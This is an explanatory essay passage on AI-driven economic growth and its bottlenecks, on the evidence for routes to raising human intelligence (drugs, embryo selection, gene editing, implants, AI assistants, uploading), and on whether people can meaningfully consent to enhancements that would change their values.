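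In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, studies what happens after AI can do all work. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as arts and crafts, which can stay fixed while the economy grows. He proves that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work if computing power keeps growing. Where every task is a bottleneck, output becomes A × (Q + H), where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to replace all human workers, and A is the output per unit of computing power. People still add to output, but it can grow without them. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of the computers, so abundance alone would not determine who receives the goods.

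In Restrepo's model, output grows as fast as computing power and does not explode. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) adds a feedback loop between data and capital and gets a more extreme result. More production generates more data, which allows machines to do more tasks, which raises production again. Either data or capital alone gives finite growth, but together they can make output infinite within a finite time.

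Critics of Restrepo doubt that machines will be able to do every bottleneck task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) takes its title from the old observation that tasks easy for people, such as walking and handling objects, tend to be hard for machines. If even one essential physical task remains impossible to automate, human labor stays necessary, even with unlimited computing power. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, add that shortages of rare minerals, space and energy could also hold back growth, and better robots would not solve that problem. But they also think Restrepo assumes more automation than his argument needs. AI wouldn't have to be able to replace athletes, for example, if the rest of the economy could grow without more of them.

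AI research can have bottlenecks of its own. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models automated researchers that find ways to run more copies of themselves on the same computers. If doubling their total research less than doubles the supply of automated researchers, each round of progress adds too few researchers to complete the next round as quickly. The intelligence explosion then slows down, and so would any economic growth that depended on it.

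Forecasts for the next few years are more modest. Jones and Tonetti cite Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and Aghion and Bunel's reply that it would add 0.7. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, which the Forecasting Research Institute and others ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year by 2030. The experts expected growth of only about 4 percent even if AI surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks. They disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

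Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the wider disagreement to bottlenecks, which economists consider much more serious than people in the AI industry do. Among the optimists, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones expects. The economist Anton Korinek, who studies the same feedback loops, expects robots that build more robots to follow soon after AI lowers the value of mental work.

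Most of these forecasts cover the whole economy rather than material goods alone. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may still do some jobs for decades, such as comforting a confused dementia patient at night or running a kindergarten. Such work could hold back GDP, but it isn't needed to make a washing machine. If robots took over every step from mining to delivery, washing machines could become very cheap even if the rest of the economy grew slowly.

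Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, told Patel that nothing is yet fully automated if one counts the people who made the machines and the people who made the machines used to build them. When their labor is included, workers still receive about half of the income from making computers and electronics in the United States. But Trammell expects some supply chains to become fully automated.

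### Productivity and the price of AI

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The bureau revised the figure to 2.4 percent in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), dated December 8. Both figures are close to the average of 2.2 percent since 1947. In the third quarter alone, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, but one quarter is too short to establish a trend. Manufacturing productivity, which matters most for material goods, fell 0.1 percent over the year.

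The price of AI has fallen quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year, four times faster than the cost of DNA sequencing and 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates, ranging from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold a year at some levels of performance.

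Test scores also don't capture everything that finished work requires. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that real work includes failed attempts, checks, and a person who approves the result, and that the cost of all this probably falls much more slowly. Another asked how much of the decline comes from investors subsidizing AI companies' losses. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that none of six leading models met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees on real tasks.

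Thinking has thus become far cheaper while productivity has grown at about its usual rate. Bottlenecks would explain this, and computing offers a precedent. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. The US economy has kept growing at around 2 percent a year since then.

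The figures are evidence against the faster of Jones and Tonetti's two simulations, which begins with growth of 4.2 percent, but they are much weaker evidence about whether machines will eventually do everything. In the slower simulation, the economy follows almost the same path for 75 years whether growth later explodes or fades to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5 percent a year. Ordinary productivity figures would therefore give little warning of which was coming. Robots making a material good from start to finish would be a better sign.

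### What stays scarce

Growth of 30 percent a year would soon meet physical limits. People now use about 20 terawatts of power, and about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. If energy use grew by 30 percent a year, it would exceed that sunlight in about 35 years. More efficient machines would delay this, as would moving industry into space, but space has limits too. Restrepo puts the economy's present computing capacity at 10²¹ operations a second and cites an estimate that it could one day reach 10⁵⁴. At 30 percent a year, even that increase would take only about 290 years.

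If automated production raised economic growth to 30 percent a year, people would have ten times as many goods in nine years, instead of the 116 it would take at 2 percent. Energy and matter are finite, but everyone could have a comfortable home long before the economy reached those limits.

Homes in a particular place would still be scarce. Robots could build taller towers or artificial islands, but they cannot put a million people on the same stretch of seafront. If 1,000 people want one of ten apartments there and everyone's income triples, the price will probably triple too, and 990 of them will still not get one.

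The best location is a positional good, something whose value depends on having more of it than others. Rank is the purest case, because only one person can be the richest in town or win a race. Intelligence is partly positional too, insofar as people want it in order to get ahead. Thompson and colleagues note that Restrepo's model leaves out positional goods and the possibility that people will have enough of something and want no more. More production can end poverty without ending competition, because it can't give everyone a higher rank.

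Other people's attention is also limited. For one person to have an audience of a million for an hour, a million people have to spend that hour listening. AI could provide endless company for anyone who only wants a good listener, but many people care whether the listener is human.

Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, described an experiment to Patel that suggests people also care who made an object. Participants offered real money for an art print made by either a person or an AI. When only one copy existed, they valued the human-made print much more highly. When there were 500 copies, its value fell sharply, but the AI print's value stayed the same. If people had wanted only to own something rare, the AI print should have lost value too. Imas thinks they wanted a connection with the artist. He expects people will still pay for goods and services that involve a human as machines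 make other things plentiful.

How much of their income they would spend this way is uncertain. Trammell compares forecasters today to a Mongolian of the distant past, who might have reasoned that once everyone had enough horses, yogurt and yurts, people would spend all their money on singers. Instead, people invented many other things to buy, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending. Trammell's main prediction is that this will happen again. But if new products stop appealing to people, they will spend a growing share of their money on land, rank and human company, whose prices will rise along with incomes.

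## Ways of raising human intelligence

To make people more intelligent, a superintelligence would need a way to change the brain or move the mind out of it. Better medicine and cheaper goods would leave people about as intelligent as they are now. Bostrom listed greater intellectual capacity among the benefits of superintelligence but did not describe a method. Several possible methods exist, at very different stages of development, and some could never help anyone already alive.

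| Route | What it changes | Whom it could help | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Chemical signals between neurons | Living people | Effects wear off, usually within hours |
| Brain stimulation | Electrical activity in part of the brain | Living people | Effects fade, sometimes after weeks |
| Embryo selection | Which embryo becomes a child | Future children only | None |
| Gene editing | DNA inside cells | Future children, perhaps living people | Only through further editing |
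| Brain-computer interface | The link between neurons and a computer | Living people | Users can switch it off, but surgery may leave damage |
| Uploading | What the mind runs on | Living people, if the copy is the same person | None with present methods, which destroy the brain |

### Drugs and brain stimulation

Methylphenidate (Ritalin) raises the levels of dopamine and norepinephrine in the gaps between neurons by slowing their removal. *The Dark Side of "Smart Drugs"*, a 2025 review, describes research in which the drug also made students more interested in monotonous work such as mathematical exercises. A student who gets higher marks on it may simply be tolerating boredom for longer, without thinking any better.

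Researchers compare such effects by dividing the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. *Acute caffeine intervention and cognitive performance*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pooled 14 studies of people aged 20 and under. A dose of caffeine improved their performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to lift an average person above about 66 percent of those who had none. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so the same gain in IQ would be six points. But these studies tested attention, speed and self-control, and caffeine improved speed more than accuracy, which rose by only 0.21 standard deviations.

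Stronger drugs have not done better in healthy adults. A 2020 meta-analysis by Roberts and colleagues found an average benefit of 0.21 for methylphenidate and 0.12 for modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Cognitive Interventions for Healthy and Mild Cognitive Impairment* gives 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.34) for healthy people in drug-free programs. The tests differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that prescription drugs work better than mental exercise.

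A drug can also make people try harder but perform worse. Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy adults puzzles that involved packing the most valuable set of items into a limited space. Participants spent more time and made more moves on methylphenidate, modafinil or dextroamphetamine than on placebo, but the sets they chose were worth less.

Brain stimulation uses a weak current through the scalp, or a magnetic field, to alter the activity of the neurons below. Grover and colleagues (2022) found one of the more durable effects in a study of 150 people aged 65 to 88. Participants received 20 minutes of alternating current a day for four days. They became better at recalling either the beginning or the end of a list of words, depending on where the current was applied and at what frequency, and the improvement lasted at least a month. Because memory declines with age, the stimulation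 may have partly restored what participants had lost. Recalling a list is also a small part of intelligence.

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce objects to drugs more generally because their benefits don't accumulate. Each day's dose starts from the same unenhanced brain. A person could take a drug for life, but would be enhanced only while the supply lasted. This also makes drugs the easiest method to give up, since anyone who dislikes the result can stop taking them.

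### Embryo selection

Couples who use in vitro fertilization often produce several embryos. A company can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds the tiny effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. The parents then choose which embryo to transfer to the womb.

Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* objects to the phrase "genetic optimization" because selecting an embryo doesn't alter it. For the same reason, selection isn't enhancement in the strict sense, since the parents have a different child and no one becomes more intelligent than they would have been. Nor does it raise the intelligence of the parents, who may have hoped to be offered enhancement too. Whether people may make such choices for a future child is part of the problem of consent.

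Selection is still worth studying closely because it is the one route with a simple formula for the expected gain:

Gain in IQ points = 15 × E(n) × √(R² / 2)

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. E(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution, which is how far the best of n embryos should be above the average, in standard deviations of the score. It is 1.16 for 5 embryos and 1.54 for 10. R² is the share of the variation in intelligence that the score predicts through direct genetic effects, those of a person's own genes. The formula halves R² because genetic variation among full siblings is only about half that in the population.

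With 10 embryos and a score that predicts 10 percent of the variation in IQ, the gain is 15 × 1.54 × √0.05, or about 5 IQ points. That would move an average child to about the 63rd percentile. The table shows other cases. Its last column is close to an upper limit, because twin studies attribute about half of the variation in general cognitive ability to genes.

| Embryos | 5 percent predicted | 10 percent | 20 percent | 50 percent |
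|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 8.9 | 14.0 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 10.9 | 15.4 | 24.3 |

The gain grows with the square root of the variance a score predicts, so the score has to predict four times as much to double the gain. Adding embryos helps even less. Going from 10 to 1,000 only about doubles the gain, and 10 healthy embryos is already an optimistic number for one couple.

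### Why the estimates disagree

In September 2026 the American company Nucleus Genomics presented a model that predicts a difference of 14.3 IQ points between the best and worst of ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. This is the largest number in the advertising, but it overstates the benefit of the test, because parents who didn't use it would get an average embryo, not the worst one. The company's own figure for the advantage over an average embryo is 7.2 points. Komando (2026) mentions an outside analysis that puts it nearer 5.

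Nucleus's arithmetic is otherwise standard. Its model explained about 19 percent of the variation in the company's test among family members. With that figure and ten embryos, the formula gives a gain of 7.1 points. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that a competitor, Herasight, claims 6 to 9 points. The formula gives about the same range if a score predicts 20 percent of the variation and parents choose among 6 to 20 embryos.

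Independent estimates are mostly lower because they use lower values of R². The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gives an upper limit of 6 points from 10 embryos. This assumes the best possible score based on common variants, which one large study of siblings estimated would explain 14 percent of the variance. The best published score at the time explained 4.9 percent, which gives a gain of 3.6 points. Gwern's *Embryo selection* had earlier calculated an upper limit of 9 points, based on an estimate that common variants explain at least 33 percent of the variance, and a gain of about 3 points using the best score available in 2016.

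Much of the disagreement is about how well polygenic scores predict differences within families. Suppose that parents with high scores also tend to own more books and live near better schools. Their children will do well on tests partly because of the home, and a score fitted to the whole population will include some of that effect. Embryos of the same couple would share a home, so that part of the prediction doesn't help to choose between them. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence* measured how much weaker prediction is within families, using a British sample with 3,306 pairs of non-identical twins. The correlation between score and general cognitive ability was 0.30 in unrelated adults. The correlation between differences in twins' scores and differences in their abilities was 0.15.

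With 10 embryos, a within-family effect of 0.15 implies a gain of roughly 2.4 IQ points, though statistical uncertainty alone allows anything from about 1 to 4. The population effect would have implied a gain of 5 points. Lee (2025) cites a more favorable result, in which the within-family effect was about 80 percent of the population effect, rather than 50 percent. Because the gain is proportional to the within-family effect, this would raise the estimate from 2.4 points to nearly 4.

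Measurement error, by contrast, makes scores look less predictive of ability than they are. Many of these studies rely on a test of 13 questions that takes a few minutes, and people who take it twice often get different results. No score can predict these chance differences. If only 60 percent of the variation on the test reflects real ability, a score that predicts 12 percent of the variation in test results predicts 20 percent of the variation in ability (0.12 / 0.6). Correcting for this is reasonable, since parents care about ability rather than test results, but it raises the estimated gain by almost 30 percent and depends on knowing how unreliable the test is.

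All of these numbers are predictions. Radar Digital notes that Nucleus's results come from mathematical models, not from following children born after selection. No one has yet measured the effect of embryo selection on intelligence, and doing so would take most of two decades. Real gains should also be smaller than the formula gives, because the top embryo may fail to implant, parents may prefer one with a lower risk of disease, and predictions are less reliable for families without European ancestry.

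The American Society for Reproductive Medicine stated in December 2025 that polygenic screening lacked the evidence of safety and efficacy to be offered as a clinical service. In September 2026 the advertising industry's National Advertising Division concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. The company said it would appeal. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) contrasts these services with tests for single-gene conditions such as sickle cell anemia. Those tests are established medicine, but their reliability is not evidence that IQ scores for embryos are accurate.

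### Gene editing

Editing could in principle add helpful gene variants that neither parent has, while embryo selection can only choose among the combinations of genes that the parents produce. But intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects. Suppose each edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a generous figure. A gain of 20 points would take 100 edits, and if each had a 1 percent chance of causing an unwanted change, the chance of avoiding any such change would be only 37 percent. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight said in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

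Doctors can already edit genes in living patients. In 2025 a team in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare metabolic disease by correcting a single mutation in his liver cells. The liver is a relatively easy target because it takes up the fatty particles that carry the editing machinery. An adult brain is harder to edit because it has about 86 billion neurons behind a barrier that keeps most such particles out. Many variants associated with intelligence probably act while the brain is forming, and editing them at 40 would not redo that development.

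Pearce is more hopeful about adults. He expects people to rewrite their own genes with the help of computer models, each improvement making them better at designing the next, in a biological version of the intelligence explosion. One obstacle is side effects, as his own example shows. In 1999, Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for part of the NMDA receptor, which neurons use to strengthen their connections. The mice learned faster but were also more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggests a second edit to dull the pain, and admits that the factors to consider would soon multiply. The number of pairs of edits that could interact rises from 45 with ten edits to 4,950 with a hundred.

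No trial has raised a person's intelligence by editing genes. Pearce thinks proper trials in people would take decades and that ethics committees would reject most of them, so he expects enthusiasts to experiment on themselves. These experiments would cause accidents before they produced reliable knowledge. A person who regretted an edit could try to reverse it with another, but the second edit would carry the same risk. If a person had been edited as an embryo, their descendants would also inherit the change.

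### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface records the activity of neurons, usually through electrodes in or on the brain, and software translates it into words or movements. Some devices also stimulate neurons. Vinge hoped that brain-computer interfaces would make people superhumanly intelligent, but their successes so far have been in restoring lost abilities.

In one of the best results, Card and colleagues (2024) implanted 256 electrodes in a 45-year-old man with ALS whose speech had become very hard to understand. The system read the signals his brain sent toward his speech muscles as he tried to talk. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, it got 97.5 percent of words right. It let him talk with his family again, and he conversed at about 32 words a minute. Most people speak at around 150 words a minute, so a healthy person would speak more slowly with the same implant than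 without it.

The nearest thing to a test of raised ability is a memory study by Hampson and colleagues (2018). They worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region that forms memories, so that doctors could locate their seizures. The researchers recorded the patterns of brain activity that preceded successful recall, then stimulated the region with similar patterns. Memory improved by more than a third on the tasks they used. But epilepsy often damages memory, and the study compared patients only with themselves, so it doesn't show that an implant can raise anyone's memory above the normal range.

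The trials published by 2025 recruited people with paralysis, ALS, epilepsy and similar conditions. None showed that a brain-computer interface makes a healthy person more intelligent, and few could have tried, because it is hard to justify opening the skull of someone with nothing to treat. Decoding speech works because the speaker has already chosen the words and the software only has to read them from brain activity. Improving someone's reasoning would be harder, because engineers would have to write useful thoughts into the brain, and nobody knows what pattern of activity corresponds to understanding a theorem.

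### AI assistants

People can already get help with their reasoning from a machine, without surgery, by asking it. In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the classic argument for counting outside aids as part of the mind. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps addresses in a notebook he always carries. He consults it as other people consult their memories, so they concluded that the notebook is part of his memory. An AI assistant that someone always carries and trusts might be part of their reasoning in the same way.

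Otto's notebook, though, holds only things he once learned, whereas an assistant can solve a problem its user has never understood. The assistant's provider can also alter it or cut off access. A person with an assistant can do more, but enhancement increases the person's own ability, which can be tested by taking the assistant away.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practice mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, or only their notes and textbooks. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and the tutoring version by 127 percent. All the students then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practiced without AI. Those who had used the tutoring version did about as well as the students who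 had practiced without AI, despite their much higher practice scores.

Experienced professionals may lose skill too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. Doctors working without AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of procedures before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterward. The study was not randomized, so differences between the earlier and later patients could explain part of the drop.

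These results come from particular tools, and one of them comes from a few hours of practice. Amodei imagines an AI coach that studies a person and helps them learn to be more effective. If people kept the skills after the coaching ended, that would be enhancement through teaching. An assistant that does the work for them may leave them less able than before.

### Uploading

An upload, or whole-brain emulation, is a model that reproduces the brain's inner workings as well as its behavior. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) contrasts this with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the language model would probably invent a plausible one, while a true emulation would find the memory itself or report that there was none.

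To map a brain's wiring in enough detail, scientists now preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. AI traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The brain has to be dead, and the process destroys it. Researchers can't tell from the wiring alone how strongly each connection acts, so they also want recordings of the same brain's activity from when it was alive.

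By 2025, researchers had complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit flies, and they had scanned whole brains of larval zebrafish and were correcting the tracings. Recording lagged behind mapping, and no one had recorded every electrical spike from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, not even a worm's. Researchers had also used large computers to run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but these used much-simplified neurons and lacked the data to make them resemble any particular person.

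The cost of mapping a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the neurons of one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. For a price of $1 million a person, the cost per neuron would have to fall by a factor of nearly nine million. Costs have fallen a lot before. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so a large supply of AI researchers could make a big difference.

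Even so, the technical obstacles, at least, support Amodei's placing uploading outside his window of five to ten years. Researchers do not yet know which details an emulation needs. Neurons and their connections may be enough, or an emulation may also have to include hormones, supporting cells and individual molecules.

Uploading, if it worked, would move a person's mind from brain to computer. That step would be irreversible, but later changes to the mind could be easier to reverse than any other form of enhancement. Engineers could save a copy before each change and restore it if the person disliked the result, although the restored copy would not remember the trial.

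### What a superintelligence could add

Most of these routes are limited partly by a lack of knowledge. A superintelligence might design drugs that act on one circuit instead of the whole brain, or identify which genetic variants affect intelligence and which are only correlated with it. The Infinitesimal describes one finding that still has no convincing explanation. In an analysis of British data, genes that seemed to raise a child's cognitive ability directly tended to go with lower ability when they acted through the parents, with a correlation of −0.59.

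Better knowledge would help embryo selection least. By the formula, even a perfect score and 1,000 embryos would add only about 24 points, enough to produce gifted children but not a new kind of mind. Anomaly hopes that laboratories will learn to grow eggs from other cells, which would make that many embryos possible. The formula is also less reliable at those extremes, because no one knows whether the effects of so many variants keep adding up.

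Other obstacles may be trade-offs in the brain itself. Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg proposed in 2009 that anyone trying to improve the body should first ask why evolution hasn't already done so. Sometimes the reason no longer applies, and enhancement could take advantage of the changed conditions. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, which was a serious drawback when food was scarce but matters little for most people in rich countries. Pearce makes a similar point about the birth canal, which limited the size of the skull.

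The harder trade-offs involve how the brain works. A brain that changes easily learns quickly, but it can also overwrite what it has learned. Amodei suggests that researchers might return an adult brain to an earlier, more plastic state to treat conditions that depend on its structure. The same treatment could help a healthy adult learn like a child, but it could also put old memories and habits at risk. Close attention to one thing likewise means ignoring others, some of which matter. A superintelligence could look for better compromises, or use separate drugs to protect old memories while new ones form. Nobody knows whether a biological brain has much room for such improvements, and the faster mice show that an improvement can do harm that researchers weren't looking for.

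Uploading would remove some of these limits, such as skull size and energy supply, but an emulation would inherit the design of the brain it copied. Engineers could run it ten times faster without understanding how it thinks. This would let a person do a year's thinking in about five weeks, but it might not let them think anything that was beyond them before. To make the mind better at reasoning, engineers would have to understand it well enough to redesign it.

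The routes also differ in how soon researchers can check the results. They can test a drug's effect on attention in an afternoon and learn within weeks whether to try another. A child selected as an embryo in the first year of Amodei's forecast would be nine at most when the forecast period ended. If enhancement reaches adults within that period, it will most likely come through drugs, stimulation or implants, whose measured gains in healthy people are still small or absent.

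## Whether a person can consent to becoming a different mind

In the optimistic picture, people are offered greater intelligence and may turn it down. Medicine's rule for offers like this is informed consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* gives the checklist that many health professionals use: the patient has the capacity to decide, has been given the relevant information, understands it, and chooses voluntarily. Doctors apply this checklist mostly to operations and drug trials that don't change a patient's values, but a large increase in intelligence might change them.

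### The four conditions

Most adults would have the capacity to decide whether to accept enhancement. They can express a choice, understand facts, appreciate what the facts mean for their own lives, and reason about them. Doctors assess capacity separately for each decision and look for a minimum level of ability. A surgeon usually understands an operation far better than the patient, but the patient still decides. By the same rule, a superintelligence could not declare people incompetent just because it was cleverer.

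Nobody would know all the effects of enhancement on the first volunteers, so disclosure to them would be difficult. People in early drug trials also agree to unknown risks, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, ignorance that comes purely from the early stage of research is compatible with informed consent. But some courts require doctors to disclose whatever a reasonable patient would want to know. A reasonable person considering enhancement would want to know whether they would still love their family afterward, which no one could tell the first volunteers.

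Understanding is the hardest condition to meet. In *Cognitive Enhancement as Transformative Experience*, Tubig and Klein describe interviews with people who had a close relative with dementia and were at risk of it themselves. The participants watched short videos about imaginary brain implants, including one that would make their short-term memory better than it had ever been. One person welcomed returning to the abilities they had at 20, but said of anything higher, "I have no idea what that would be like." Others also found it hard to picture. Tubig and Klein acknowledge that the videos may have given them too little information. It is also possible that no amount would have been enough.

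Philosophers disagree about whether a person can consent to an outcome they understand poorly. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even if the person doesn't understand everything the other party ought to disclose. Others think it is enough for people to know that they understand the outcome poorly and to want the treatment anyway. On these views, a volunteer could knowingly agree to a gamble. Such consent would rule out fraud and force, but the volunteer might still have no good reason to take the gamble.

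People would also have to be free to refuse. A threat would make their consent invalid. Many bioethicists think consent is also invalid when an offer is so attractive that a person can't weigh the risks, and an offer of unlimited life might be that attractive. Having no good alternative is less of a problem. A dying person might see uploading as their only chance, but doctors accept consent from patients who need an unpleasant drug to survive. Social pressure, or manipulation by the machine making the offer, could undermine free choice more seriously.

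Even some enthusiasts for enhancement do not treat the right to refuse it as absolute. Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, wants people to be able to choose stagnation over growth, but he counts choice as one value to balance against happiness and growth. Volunteers in medical research may withdraw at any time, but a person who accepted an irreversible enhancement would lose that right as soon as it took effect.

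### Paul's argument about transformative choices

In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), the Yale philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that Dracula offers someone a single chance to become a vampire. A friend who has already accepted says that life as a vampire is very good, but that only vampires can understand why. Paul thinks many real decisions are like this, especially the decision to have a first child. A choice is transformative if a person cannot imagine its outcome beforehand and the choice changes the values they would use to judge that outcome.

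Some enhancements would not involve such a choice. Being able to remember a longer shopping list, for example, probably wouldn't change anyone's values. Tubig and Klein think this depends on which ability improves and by how much.

Under the usual theory of rational choice, people should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. Paul argues that people can't do this for a transformative choice, because they can't assign a value to a life without knowing what living it would be like. Even if they could, the choice would change their values, so they would have one set of numbers from before it and another from after.

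Suppose a woman's life now contains nine units of family life and three of scientific discovery, and she values each unit of family life at 10 and each unit of discovery at 2. Enhancement would swap the two amounts and also the two values.

| Option | Family life | Discovery | Total by her present values | Total by her later values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay as she is | 9 | 3 | 96 | 48 |
| Accept enhancement | 3 | 9 | 48 | 96 |

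A person making a transformative choice might be satisfied with either life once she was living it. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, point out that this is a problem for laws meant to make people better off by their own judgment, because that test may give no single answer.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of the values a person holds at different times. With equal weights, both of the woman's options score 72. If the weights depended on how long she would hold each set of values, those she held over thousands of years of enhanced life would outweigh almost everything she cares about now. Paul objects that this method treats a person's future selves like other people whose interests have to be balanced. It also requires a common scale for both sets of values, which is only assumed in the table.

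### Three ways to choose anyway

In *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015), Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue that people can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. They imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe what they saw. It would still be reasonable to look. Prospective parents can likewise learn a good deal from people who already have children.

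Nobody has undergone a large enhancement, so the first volunteer would have no testimony to rely on. The hundredth would have testimony only from early volunteers, who might enjoy novelty more than most people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Sarah Moss's related argument that if half of all parents call childbirth miraculous, a woman can't conclude that she has a 50 percent chance of finding it so unless she knows that she isn't in some group with a different rate.

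A person whose present life is bad enough may have good reason to choose an unknown outcome, even without testimony about what it is like. Someone dying of ALS, for example, could reasonably choose an upload with an uncertain result over certain death. That reasoning doesn't help a healthy, contented person decide whether to become more intelligent.

Paul's own solution is for people to decide by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. This doesn't require testimony, so even the first volunteer could do it. But the same curiosity would be an equally good reason to become a vampire. The philosopher Agnes Callard objects that this approach gives people no way to rank one discovery above another. *Choosing to be changed* adds that it overlooks moral reasons and the commitments that make up a person's identity. For example, a father of young children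 should consider how his enhancement would affect them, however curious he is.

People can also choose based on their higher-order values, their values about what kind of person to be and what to care about. Callard describes people who aspire to a value they only partly understand, such as a beginner who wants to learn to appreciate wine. The beginner has a real reason to start and understands that reason better with each lesson. Someone who has always wanted to understand physics could want more intelligence for a similar reason.

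This works well for small improvements, because people can check along the way whether they are getting closer to what they wanted. It works less well for a sudden, very large one, which might remove the interest in physics altogether. In *Transformative Choices*, Chang distinguishes choices that change people through later events from choices in which the act of choosing itself changes them. Committing to a marriage could be the second kind. A brain implant would work through later events, and its effects might have little to do with what the person had committed to.

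### Approval after the change

Enhanced people will probably say they are glad they accepted. The endorsement problem is that they would say the same thing if the procedure had installed that approval in their brains.

Paul and Healy, in *Transformative Treatments*, use an imaginary experiment to illustrate the problem. Psychologists randomly divide students into two groups and have a vampire bite everyone in one of them. Beforehand, only a few students like the idea of becoming vampires. Afterward, all those who were bitten report richer lives and say they would never go back. The bite replaced their preferences, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they had always secretly wanted to be vampires.

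Readers of that story know what a bite does, but researchers usually don't know whether a treatment has revealed people's preferences or replaced them. Paul and Healy show this with a more realistic case. Suppose students become more selfish after an economics course and say they are now more rational. The course may have taught them to pursue what they always wanted or indoctrinated them. A randomized trial can show that the course caused the change, but both explanations predict that result. Testing how selfish each student was beforehand would show more precisely whom the course affects, but not how. Asking the students wouldn't settle the question either, because successful indoctrination would affect their answers.

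Approval may therefore provide almost no evidence that an enhancement is good. Suppose 95 percent of people approve after a good enhancement, and 99 percent after a procedure that installs approval. If researchers think the two are equally likely, hearing one volunteer approve should lower their estimate that the enhancement is good from 50 percent to 49 percent (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.99)). Hearing one express regret should raise it to 83 percent (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01)). A few complaints would be reassuring because they would show that the procedure had left people able to disapprove of it.

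Some procedures will fail to make people more intelligent, and asking those people how they feel would give researchers more useful evidence. If they are as delighted as people whose procedures worked, their approval doesn't depend on the benefit they were supposed to receive. Researchers could also check whether a procedure alters the brain circuits involved in satisfaction and attachment. A memory implant that left those circuits alone would be less suspicious than one that changed them, though better memory could still change a person's values indirectly.

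Volunteers could write down beforehand what they would regard as a bad result, such as losing interest in their children. Their families could then report whether it had happened. An enhanced person might answer that the old standard was mistaken. Unenhanced people could sometimes check the reasons, just as they can use a computer to check a proof they don't fully understand. But a computer can't check value judgments, such as whether a new pleasure is worth losing an old friendship.

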